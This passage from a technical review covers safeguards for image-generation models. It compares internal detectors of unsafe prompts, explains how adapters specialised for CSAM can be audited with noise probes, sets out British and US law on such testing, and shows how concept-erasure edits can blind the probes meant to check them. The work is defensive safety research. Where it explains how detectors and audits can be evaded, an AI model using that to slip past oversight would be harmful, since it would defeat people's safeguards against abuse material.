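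Li, Wu and colleagues compared CSTI with three prompt detectors and three others that read internal signals, including IGD and Liu's detector, Wukong. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary safe prompts. A separate test used 1,600 safe prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Detector | What it reads | Unsafe requests caught | False alarms on safe lookalikes |
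|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW text classifier | Prompt | 25.0% | 38.4% |
| GuardT2I | Encoded prompt | 41.8% | 26.1% |
| Latent Guard | Encoded prompt | 42.8% | 14.2% |
| DAG | Attention maps | 60.0% | 8.1% |
| IGD | Predicted noise | 75.9% | 16.2% |
| Wukong | Denoiser activations | 77.6% | 18.2% |
| CSTI | Difference between the two runs | 92.4% | 8.3% |

The internal detectors clearly beat the prompt detectors at catching unsafe requests, and CSTI's lead held on all five generators tested. Its false-alarm rate is harder to interpret because the researchers adapted CSTI and the other trainable detectors with 200 of the lookalikes before the second test. This may also have changed how many unsafe requests they catch. CSTI is also designed to stop risky requests even when they would not have produced unsafe pictures, so some of the requests it catches would have been harmless.

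A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a public service. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, CSTI would catch about 92 of them and stop 495 harmless ones, so about five out of six stopped requests would be harmless. An operator could stop fewer harmless requests by letting flagged pictures finish and checking them with a stronger image filter, but that would lose the time saved by stopping early.

Early stopping would also save little computing time in the example above. Stopping at step 15 cut the time for a blocked request by 61 to 72% (from 21.2 to 8.2 seconds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium), but this would reduce the service's total computing time by less than 4%, and most of that saving would come from harmless pictures stopped by mistake. Early stopping is useful mainly where a large share of requests are harmful.

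### Compared with filters outside the model

Operators usually filter both the prompt and the finished image. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, tested whether internal checks work better than these two filters on five recent open models, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 klein.

InGuard has three parts. A classifier reads the text encoder's vectors and blocks the worst requests. For requests of middling risk, InGuard edits the vectors to remove the harmful concept and continues. Roughly halfway through denoising, a second classifier looks at an estimate of the finished picture. In the notation of rectified flow, where the denoiser estimates the rate of change v = ε − x₀, this estimate needs only one subtraction:

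x̂₀ = z_t − t v

With a perfect v, the result is exactly x₀. In practice it is a rough preview, still in compressed form.

On a test of 10,000 prompts covering pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters, between 44% and 57% of results were safe without any protection. The outside filters raised this to between 97.0% and 98.8%, and InGuard raised it to between 97.9% and 98.8%. The outside filters also blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests, while InGuard blocked or noticeably changed 2.6% to 4.5% of them. InGuard added about 100 million parameters, compared with 371 million for the outside filters.

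Much of this advantage may come from InGuard's policy of editing many requests that the outside filters refused, rather than from the internal signals. Wang, Li and colleagues also did not match the thresholds. The prompt classifiers provide a cleaner comparison. The classifier that read the generator's own text encoder wrongly flagged 3.8 to 6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% for the better of two outside classifiers, and it graded the risks more accurately. An outside classifier built on an equally large language model might do as well, but running it would mean processing the prompt a second time.

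For images, checking the finished picture still works best. InGuard's halfway detector scored 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than an image filter on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. That loss is small, and the detector skips at least half of the denoising steps when it blocks a request. However, those steps are only part of the total time, and the study did not measure the actual delay.

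Using a separate detector for each generator is a burden for a platform that hosts many. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning the half-finished grid into a small, rough picture that one shared detector can check for any model. A new generator needs only a new linear decoder, which takes about 100 examples to fit. This decoder runs in 0.2 seconds, compared with 8.1 for the usual one, and uses far less memory.

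At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard caught 88 to 94% of the unsafe pictures from the five generators used in training. On four generators not used in training, it caught 87% for Qwen-Image and 85% for Z-Image, but only 66% for SDXL and 65% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. An ordinary image filter flagged every picture at this step, so an operator can't save time simply by running an existing filter earlier.

### Harm that lies in the combination

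Some pictures are harmful only because of what their parts suggest together. A syringe and white powder are each harmless, but side by side they suggest drug use. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 51 such pairs and had people check that each object was acceptable alone. FLUX.1 drew both objects in 99% of the pictures, and almost all of those conveyed the harmful meaning.

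Existing filters did poorly on these pictures. Stable Diffusion's own image filter caught none of them, and the best image filter caught 53%. A prompt filter caught 83%, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe examples.

Internal signals may not reveal that a combination of objects is harmful. When the researchers examined FLUX.1's attention maps, they found the two objects but no separate sign of the harmful combination. AHV-D&S depends on the same kind of attention. It can work on a disguised request for nudity because the model still has to draw a naked body, and in one example the method picked out the words "body" and "skin". But the model can draw a syringe next to powder without representing drug use.

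Attention maps for a few examples are weak evidence, and a trained probe might find a signal in them that people can't see. The probe would still have to recognise pairs that were not in its training data. Two detectors of finished images caught 91% and 85% of pictures when the same pairs appeared in training and testing, but only 68% and 70% when they were trained on half of the pairs and tested on the other half.

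## Can a model be audited without making an image?

The detectors in the previous section examine a picture while the model is generating it, so they help only a company that runs the generator. A platform that hosts files for download has to judge a LoRA adapter before anyone uses it. The platform could load the adapter, try some prompts and look at the pictures, but this takes time, can miss what the adapter does, and may be a crime if the pictures could be CSAM.

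*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that hundreds of thousands of new adapters were trained on Civitai in one month. Many adapters respond to a trigger word their maker chose. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that uploaders may omit this word from the description or disguise it, and that finding a prompt that works can take hundreds of attempts for one model. The classifiers that then check the images were trained mostly on photographs and make more mistakes on generated images. Platforms therefore rely heavily on uploaders' labels and other people's complaints.

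### When a test is a crime

In Britain it is illegal to make or possess AI-generated CSAM. According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law either blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce such material or exposes them to serious legal risk for doing so. Developers therefore can't find out when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked. The same problem affects tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

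Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. These testers could investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology, such as an adapter, to create prohibited material, and whether a general-purpose generator can create it. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The regulations can include conditions, fees, and fines for testers who break the conditions.

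Section 111 allows testing only after Parliament has approved regulations and ministers have then authorised each tester. No regulations appear to be in place yet. Until they are, a British company that tests its model by trying to generate CSAM still risks prosecution.

In August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed the offence of making or possessing a generator of child sexual abuse images as not in force, so the Free Press Journal's report that adapting a model is already illegal seems to have been premature. Once in force, the offence will affect even audits that make no images, because the auditor has to possess the adapter. The Act provides a defence for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Ministers could also use the testing power to let organisations possess such models, according to the government's factsheet on the Act.

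The United States seems to have no comparable route to authorisation. Suriyakumar and colleagues state that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful there, whatever the intent and even if the attempt fails. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that Section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers obscene images of minors even when the child depicted does not exist. Prosecutors have used Section 1466A to charge a man with generating such images in Stable Diffusion.

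Several proposals would give testers legal protection. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Stanford research recommending that Congress create a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from prosecution for good-faith tests. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues in a *New York Times* essay that current laws don't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which deters companies from testing (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*). In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI also asks the states for a safe harbour and clearer rules on attempts. An industry guide, Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, advises testers to imitate real offenders' methods only as far as the law allows.

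### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Yuan and colleagues developed an audit called PAIA, short for prompt-agnostic image-free auditing. It relies on the task that a denoiser learns in training, which is to estimate the noise in a noisy picture. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an adapter has learned a certain cartoon character. The auditor takes an example picture of the character, adds known noise ε to get a noisy grid z, and runs both the base model and the fine-tuned model on it. In simplified form, the comparison is

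gain = ‖ε_base(z) − ε‖² − ‖ε_tuned(z) − ε‖²

If the base model's error is 0.30 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.22, the drop of 0.08 suggests that fine-tuning taught the model something about this character. Yuan and colleagues use a calibrated form of this comparison, which they call conditional calibrated error. The base model is always available, because an adapter can't run without it.

PAIA never has to generate an image. It makes the comparison late in denoising, when the prompt matters less than in the early steps, so the auditor can get a useful result without knowing the trigger word.

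Yuan and colleagues tested PAIA on 320 models that they had fine-tuned themselves, each on one celebrity or cartoon character, and then on 690 models from Civitai. The Civitai models covered 174 celebrities, 145 cartoon characters, 192 subjects from video games and 179 from films. PAIA was right more than 90% of the time in both tests and ran 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods.

This kind of audit suits a company that wants to find unlicensed models of its characters, but not a platform screening for CSAM, because the auditor needs example pictures of the target and a platform can't lawfully collect CSAM. The results also cover only well-defined subjects, such as a single face. A few examples would represent a broad category such as nudity less well, because its pictures vary more.

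### Probing with noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, replace the example pictures with random noise. They call their method Gaussian probing, after the bell-shaped distribution that the noise comes from.

The auditor loads the adapter, written Δ, into its base model and starts the denoiser from a noise sample ν without a prompt. At each of T steps, the auditor records the activations H at one or more chosen layers. After repeating this with m noise samples, the auditor averages everything:

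Φ(Δ) = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ; νⱼ)

A linear classifier then assigns the adapter to a category using only Φ. The classifier is trained on adapters whose content is already known, so the auditor needs labelled adapters but no harmful images.

Noise can reveal something about an adapter because the adapter changes how the model processes any input. For small changes to the weights, the effect on the activations is approximately

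H(Δ; ν) − H(0; ν) ≈ J(ν)Δ

Here J measures how strongly each activation responds to each weight. For one activation and three weights, J might be (1, 1, 0). If one adapter changes the weights by (2, 0, 5) and another by (0, 2, −3), both raise the activation by 2, because the third weight has no effect on it. A classifier given the activations instead of the weights therefore doesn't have to learn that the third weight is irrelevant.

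With 30 steps and 512 noise samples, the method runs the denoiser 15,360 times per adapter, as many times as generating 512 images in 30 steps each. It therefore saves work over ordinary testing mainly because it needs no prompts or human reviewers. A platform can also split the work across many machines and store the result, a short list of numbers, for every adapter.

The auditor never runs the decoder that turns the compressed grid into pixels, so nobody sees a picture. But if the denoising steps run to the end, the computer briefly holds a finished image in compressed form. This might matter because the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in its rules on court orders to delete images, treats stored data as a photograph if someone could convert it into one. Those rules don't settle how the law on CSAM applies to data that exists for a moment during an audit. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider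 their method legally viable, but a platform would want a firm answer before running it on hundreds of thousands of files.

Other researchers adjust their probes until the classifier performs as well as possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues kept theirs random because adjusted probes might drift towards inputs that produce CSAM, and a court might take this as intent to generate such material.

### What the classifier picks up

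Suriyakumar and colleagues studied the method without illegal material by training 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They randomized the size of each adapter, the amount of data and the training settings so that these couldn't reveal which kind of pictures an adapter was trained on. They compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that takes the weights as input, after a random projection compresses each layer to 256 numbers.

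Both methods were almost perfect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1 dev when the test adapters came from the same picture collections as the training adapters. A harder test kept one ordinary and one adult collection out of training. On that test, Gaussian probing did better on SDXL, but the raw weights did better on the other two models.

Suriyakumar and colleagues think raw weights have this lead because classifiers using them recognise particular collections instead of sexual content. To check, they trained classifiers to tell pairs of collections apart. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, classifiers using raw weights could distinguish both two ordinary collections and an ordinary collection from an adult one. Those using Gaussian probing were close to chance on two collections of the same kind but clearly separated ordinary from adult.

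This is good evidence that the probes respond to content on those two models, but it doesn't fully explain their lead. Recognising a known collection shouldn't help a classifier with a collection it wasn't trained on. The probes also picked up differences between individual collections on SDXL, the model where they performed better on the harder test.

Some adapters change only the text encoder, and probes that read only the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 missed them. Adding probes that read the text encoder raised the share of adult-content adapters detected by 28 percentage points.

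Tests on real adapters gave a clearer reason to distrust raw weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai and labelled them as ordinary or adult based on their descriptions, sample pictures and user reports. Both methods separated the two groups about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.920 for raw weights and 0.924 for probing. AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen adult adapter higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

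Makers of adult adapters tended to use different training settings. Their median rank was 64 instead of 32, and their median learning rate was twice as high, which suggests that training changed the weights more. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as the one given the raw weights. The raw-weight classifier had apparently relied on these training habits, which an uploader can change without changing what the adapter draws.

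The researchers simulated this by rescaling the adapters in the test set so that every layer's change had the same size. The AUROC for raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, so the classifier ranked about 17 pairs in 100 wrongly instead of 8. The AUROC for Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

The theory doesn't guarantee this result. In the approximation above, doubling Δ also doubles the shift in the activations, so size can still affect probing. Rescaling also changes an adapter's behaviour slightly, because it strengthens some layers relative to others. Probing depended much less on size in this sample, but the experiment tested only one manipulation, and Suriyakumar and colleagues say that other changes to the weights need study.

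### The test on CSAM adapters

For the main test, Suriyakumar and colleagues used adapters that offenders had specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations kept the files, and the researchers never possessed the adapters or the material used to train them. The paper withholds how they gained access and where the files came from, so that nobody can use it to find the adapters. About 1,000 adapters from Civitai served as the ordinary and adult examples. The classifier had to label each adapter as ordinary, adult or CSAM.

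It identified every CSAM adapter on all three generators. Since the samples were small, this is compatible with a true detection rate below 100%. If the true rate is p, the chance of detecting all of n adapters is pⁿ. A 95% lower bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 18 adapters this gives 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.85.

| Generator | CSAM adapters detected | 95% lower bound on detection | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged as CSAM |
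|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 85% | Under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 of 34 | 92% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 74 of 74 | 96% | 4.21% |

The samples were small, so a detector that missed one adapter in seven could have produced the perfect result on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The results are still strong for samples of this size. Using raw weights gave much worse results, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87 on the comparisons that involved CSAM.

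The lower bounds hold only if the tested adapters resemble a random sample of those that people will upload, which is doubtful. If a few people made many of the 74 FLUX adapters, the classifier could have been trained on some of a maker's adapters and identified the rest by that maker's habits. Outsiders can't check this because the adapters are, justifiably, kept secret. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the categories are separable in their data, and explicitly do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

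On FLUX, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.21% of ordinary adapters as CSAM but only 1.90% of adult ones, which is odd because adult adapters should resemble CSAM adapters more closely. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat the flagged ordinary adapters simply as errors, but it would help to know what images they were trained to produce. Flagging adapters trained on innocent pictures of children would be an understandable mistake, while a random assortment would point to noise in the measurements.

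Noise is a plausible cause because computing limits and security rules allowed only 4 noise samples per adapter on FLUX, compared with 512 on the other models. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so it should be about 11 times larger on FLUX. The real difference is probably smaller because every adapter receives the same noise, which cancels part of the error. More samples might therefore lower the false-alarm rate, but they would require more computing.

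Some of the adult adapters may have been flagged correctly, since their makers could have included CSAM in the training pictures without Civitai noticing. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend inspecting these files more closely.

### From the test to a platform

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 new adapters specialise in CSAM. This rate is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. If the classifier finds all 100 and wrongly flags 4.21% of the other 99,900, it produces about 4,206 false alarms. The share of correct flags is then

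100 / (100 + 4,206) ≈ 2.3%

The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | 4,206 | 2% |
| 1.90% | 1,898 | 5% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

The share of flags that are correct also depends on the assumed number of harmful adapters. With 1,000 instead of 100, and a false-alarm rate of 4.21%, about 19% of flags would be correct.

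A platform that automatically deleted every FLUX adapter flagged by the classifier would remove about 42 harmless files for each harmful one. The classifier would be quite useful as a first screen, because it would narrow 100,000 files to about 4,300 and keep all or nearly all of the harmful ones. The platform could hold these back while staff check the description, the sample pictures and the uploader's other files. Staff could settle doubtful cases by generating pictures only if the law allowed them to or they could pass the file to an authorised tester.

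The platform could also require a higher score before it flags an adapter. The published test used the category with the highest score, so a stricter threshold might avoid many false alarms and miss few harmful adapters. Proving this would take more data. Even zero false alarms among 3,000 ordinary adapters would only just support a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or less, because a classifier with a rate of 0.1% would produce no false alarms in about 5% of such tests (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

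The British offence would also raise the legal question of whether a flag gives a platform knowledge. A platform that stores a user's file doesn't commit the offence if it was unaware that the file was a generator of child sexual abuse images and removes it promptly once it knows. A flag that is right about one time in 43 hardly amounts to knowledge, but a court might be less lenient with a platform that received thousands of flags and investigated none.

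Sorting ordinary from adult adapters is an easier use, since adult adapters are common. A mistake would usually mean a wrong label rather than an accusation of a serious crime. Uploaders label their own files, and Suriyakumar and colleagues report that many adapters labelled as safe are specialised for adult content. They also warn that screening models for what they can do may drift towards censorship unless a platform has clear rules and people who review the decisions.

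### What the probes can't see

Gaussian probing tests only whether someone trained an adapter directly on a prohibited kind of picture. Even if the result is harmless, the adapted model may still be able to produce such pictures.

People can load several adapters at once, and two that each pass the audit may together produce something that neither would produce alone. A platform can't test every combination in advance, since 100,000 adapters form about 5 billion pairs. Merged models pose a related problem because they blend several sets of weights into one file, leaving no separate adapter to examine. An auditor could still run noise through the merged model, but the classifier was trained only on single adapters, and nobody has shown that it works on anything else.

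The classifier for FLUX.1 dev could not be used directly on a new generator, because it reads particular layers of that model and was trained on 74 harmful adapters made for it. A new generator needs its own choice of layers and labelled examples, and authorised organisations can collect those examples only after offenders have started to make them. Raw-weight methods have the same problem and seem to need more examples. For the first months after a release, a platform would therefore have to rely on its other checks.

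Publication also gives offenders a reason to look for weaknesses. Suriyakumar and colleagues expect that some organisations may start using the method together with Thorn. They ask researchers who find a way around the method to report the weakness privately, and to publish only after every user has received a fix.

The largest gap is in auditing what the base model can already do. Because generators can combine concepts they learned separately, a model may be able to produce abuse material without any adapter. Gaussian probing can't easily measure this ability, because it learns by comparing many harmful and harmless adapters on the same base, and there is no such labelled set of versions of the base model itself. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether a probe could ever assess a base model without an adapter. For now, finding out what a base model can do seems to require generating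 images, the kind of test the British regulations could permit.

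## Can one concept subspace serve for both editing and auditing?

If auditors could read the same directions that engineers edit, they could look for a concept in a base model directly, which Gaussian probing can't easily do. Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues suggested an early version of this idea in *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, where they changed a diffusion model's pictures through a single SAE feature and presented the result as a step towards both controlling image generators and making them safer. Using one subspace for both jobs would save work and make safeguards easier to explain, but an edit changes the signal that auditors would read.

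### One feature to edit, sixteen to detect

In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried both uses on generators of faces, dogs and churches. They first trained an SAE on the denoiser's activations, which gave 65,536 features for faces. For each concept, such as smiling, they then trained a linear map from the features to a change in the activations, using 1,000 real images and a text description of the desired result. They took the features with the largest weights in this map as the concept's features. Finally, they changed only those features and checked the resulting picture. A feature might accompany smiling without producing it, so they treat this last step as a causal test rather than an editing tool.

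Their measure of success is the Editing Precision Ratio:

EPR = average change in the target attribute / average change in the other attributes

Classifiers score each picture before and after the edit. The ratio is the change in the edited concept's score divided by the average change in the scores for other concepts, such as age and hair colour. Using one feature per concept, CASL reached 4.47 for smiling, compared with 3.36 for the best of five editing methods. It also led on beards, youth, blond hair and big noses, but by 0.13 at most. Each test used only 32 images, and if the published spreads are standard deviations, chance could easily explain those four smaller leads.

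The ratio doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so an edit that removed smiles would score as well as one that added them. It also doesn't depend on the size of the change, so a barely visible edit can score well.

Adding features made the edits less precise. With one feature, the ratio for smiling stayed nearly constant as edit strength rose, but with several it fell because each extra feature also changed other attributes.

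Detection, by contrast, needed more features. A linear classifier using only the top feature detected smiling with 67.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 85.1% with four features and 99.3% with sixteen. For big noses, the figures were 67.5%, 73.6% and 81.8%, so He, Xiong and colleagues exaggerate in calling all five concepts nearly perfectly detectable with sixteen features.

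The earlier SAE studies found that a good detector can be a poor control. CASL shows that the reverse can also happen. Its cleanest control is a poor detector, partly because the method ranks features by their weight in the editing map, not by how well they detect the concept. Even so, CASL's best subspace for editing a smile had one dimension, while the best one for detecting a smile had at least sixteen.

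### Subspaces in the attention layers

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found concept subspaces without training an SAE. They analysed the fixed matrix that each cross-attention head in a U-Net uses to turn a word's vector into visual content. Linear algebra can split any matrix into simple components:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

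Component i measures how far the text vector extends along uᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ and adds that much of vᵢ to the picture's activations. The researchers found the components for Van Gogh's style by comparing prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". If the two text vectors extend 0.1 and 0.5 along uᵢ, and σᵢ is 3, the component contributes 3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.2 to the difference between the prompts' effects on the activations. The components with the largest contributions across all heads form the concept's subspace.

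Engineers can read this subspace as well as edit it. Bae and colleagues projected the difference between prompts with and without nudity onto the subspace and compared the result with all 49,408 tokens in the text encoder's vocabulary. Explicit words for nudity and some related words ranked highest. This reading needs only the weights and some prompts, so an auditor could do it without running the denoiser. However, it covers only what the attention layers pass on from the text, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the denoiser can draw the concept.

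The method erases a concept by setting the concept's components to zero. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after the method removed the top 20% of components. UCE and RECE are closed-form edits.

| Prompts | Original model | UCE | RECE | Components set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts from users | 25.0% | 8.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Adversarial, set A | 97.9% | 22.1% | 10.5% | 41.1% |
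| Adversarial, set B | 68.1% | 41.0% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Adversarial, set C | 69.8% | 38.1% | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial, set D | 50.7% | 21.1% | 9.2% | 8.5% |

Apart from set A, this is a good result for a method that needs no training. Removing more than 30% of the components can spoil pictures in general. The nudity subspace also includes more than nudity. The model drew complete human figures when the researchers kept only that subspace's components, and it sometimes drew an empty scene when they removed them.

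### Generators with named concepts

A developer can give a concept a fixed place in the network during training rather than search for it in a finished model. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) built generators with a layer in which particular units stand for named concepts. One term in the training loss rewards the layer for labelling the concepts correctly, and another discourages the rest of the layer from duplicating them. The same layer serves for both reading and editing because, as *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, the model can infer the concepts from the noisy picture or take values that a user has set.

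Building the layer in requires training the generator from scratch. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead added a small autoencoder to generators that were already trained. This took 14 hours on one graphics card for StyleGAN2, which generates a face in a single pass, compared with 50 hours for training from scratch. For a diffusion model, it took about 30 hours, compared with about 240.

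They also tested a concept controller, which reads the concepts but isn't part of the generator. To steer, it searches for a small change to the activations that makes its reading match the request. In the results below, a reading is correct if it agrees with an image classifier, and steering succeeds if an image that lacked the concept has it afterwards.

| Method | Generator | Readings correct | Steering succeeded | FID, original and steered |
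|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted layer | StyleGAN2 | 86.0% | 40.3% | 7.66 and 9.65 |
| Controller with search | StyleGAN2 | 83.6% | 68.0% | 7.66 and 7.65 |
| Retrofitted layer | Diffusion model | 89.8% | 23.5% | Not reported |
| Controller with search | Diffusion model | 89.8% | 56.7% | Not reported |

The retrofitted layer reduced image quality even without steering, with an FID of 9.52. The built-in layer of Ismail and colleagues barely reduced quality, with an FID of 9.1 compared with 9.0 without it. On both generators, the retrofitted layer was far better at detecting concepts than at changing them. The success rate also doesn't account for side effects, so an edit that added a smile to a face but also changed the hair would count as a success.

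For an auditor, the main weakness is that the named units don't cover everything in the picture, and the retrofitted layer puts the rest into 40 unnamed numbers. If "weapon" isn't on the list of concepts, information about a weapon has to pass through those numbers, where no label shows it. Even a listed concept could leave traces there, because the training only indirectly discourages this. In the diffusion model, the layer also works only in the later part of denoising, since earlier pictures are too noisy to label.

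*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a layer inside the network suits single-pass generators better than diffusion models, which run the network many times. It moves the concepts into the compressed grid itself, so every denoising step works on them. This might close the gap in the early steps, but a list of named concepts would still miss any that nobody thought to include.

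### How an edit blinds its audit

Suppose an engineer erases nudity by subtracting a direction w of length 1, and then checks the result with a probe along w. The probe's new reading is

w·h′ = w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0

It would be zero for any picture and any model. A weight edit that removes w permanently has the same effect on the layer's output.

In the earlier example, w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose a picture with the concept gives h = (2, 1, 3) and one without it gives h = (0.5, 0, 1). The edit changes these to (0.8, −0.6, 3) and (0.32, −0.24, 1). The probe's output is then zero for both, but the third entry still distinguishes them, and later layers can use it.

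Another common edit subtracts the direction twice. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a concept switch. After this edit, the probe would read −2 for the first picture. An auditor might take that as strong evidence that the concept is absent, although the third entry hasn't changed.

If one subspace serves for both, the edit and the audit fail on the same pictures. Suppose an edit fails for 10% of risky requests and an audit misses 10% of those failures. If the errors are unrelated, only 1% of risky requests produce harmful pictures that nobody notices. But an edit along w fails mainly when the concept reaches the picture by another route, which a probe along w can't detect either. The unnoticed share could then be close to 10%.

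The attention study includes such a reading. Before the edit, the heads' outputs for prompts with and without the concept formed separate clusters. After the researchers removed the top 10% of components, the clusters overlapped. Bae and colleagues take this as confirmation that they found the right components. But they had chosen the components that differed most between the two kinds of prompt, so removing them was bound to produce some overlap. An auditor who relied on the overlap might have declared the concept gone. In the removal tests, however, 41% of the prompts in set A still produced nudity after the researchers removed 20% of components.

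An edit can also compromise a reader without any projection. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model as a reader that answers questions about the picture being generated from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At step 6 of 28, it answered more accurately than a vision-language model given a preview of the picture. They then steered the generator by training a LoRA adapter on it until the reader gave the desired answer, such as "pencil" instead of "photography". Under the tightest limit on how much the picture could change, 40.6% of pictures showed the requested attribute, compared with 16.8% for Concept Sliders, an older method that trains adapters from pairs of prompts.

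After this training, the reader's answer is no longer good evidence about the picture, because the adapter was trained to produce that answer. Yamamoto and colleagues sensibly had a separate model judge the finished pictures. The concept controller has the same problem. Its search is designed to produce a positive reading from the controller, but a separate classifier found the concept in only 68.0% of StyleGAN2's pictures. If the search nearly always produced that reading, then in almost a third of cases it did so without changing the picture enough for the classifier to detect the concept.

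### What linear erasure guarantees

In the example with three entries, a probe along a different direction would have detected the leftover signal. A more thorough edit can prevent any linear probe from detecting the concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same with and without the concept. This is because a linear score averaged over a group equals the score of the group's average. If the average activations match, the average scores match too, and under the usual measures of error, any remaining variation in the scores only makes the predictions worse.

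LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is also the name of the paper's method, which makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

h′ = h − S⁻¹PS(h − m)

Here m is the average activation. S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part tied to the concept, and S⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the formula reduces to h − (w·h)w when the activations are already standardised and w is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. With ordinary activations, removing the component along w still makes the averages equal but usually changes more than it needs to. Removing the component along an SAE direction is not guaranteed to make the averages equal.

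The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear models. Suppose an activation is always 0 in pictures without the concept, and −1 or +1 equally often in pictures with it. Both averages are 0, but squaring the activation separates the two groups perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. A denoiser is also nonlinear, so it may be able to use information that no linear probe can find. *LEACE* conjectures that it is generally infeasible to hide a concept from every nonlinear model without destroying useful information.

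The guarantee also holds only at the edited layer, and only for the data used to compute the edit. Other layers may still encode the concept. Removing it from all of them requires editing the layers in order, because each edit changes the next layer's input. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from language models this way.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much these limits matter. They used LEACE to erase attributes of faces from the activations of four image-recognition models and then tried to recover them. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, and each range covers the four models:

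| Reader | AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, on the data used for the edit | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear probe, on new data | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new data | 0.863 to 0.903 |

These models don't generate images, so nobody tested whether a generator could redraw the erased attributes. But the exact 0.5 came from the arithmetic of the edit, and most of the information was still there when it appeared.

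An average over all images can also hide a failure. In a second test, He, Li and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from the activations for hospital X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube from the erased activations with an AUROC of 0.771. The result for all patients hid this. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest tube, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. An attacker who had only the erased activations reached 0.804, so the activations seemed to contain nothing beyond the diagnosis. Someone auditing an image generator for nudity could guard against this by testing beach scenes, portraits and medical pictures separately.

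### Checking an edit with other signals

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, designed an audit for models with erased concepts. They train the audit's SAEs only on the original model, so the edit does not affect what the features mean. They give the edited model a fixed signal taken from the original and check whether the concept returns, using random signals as a control.

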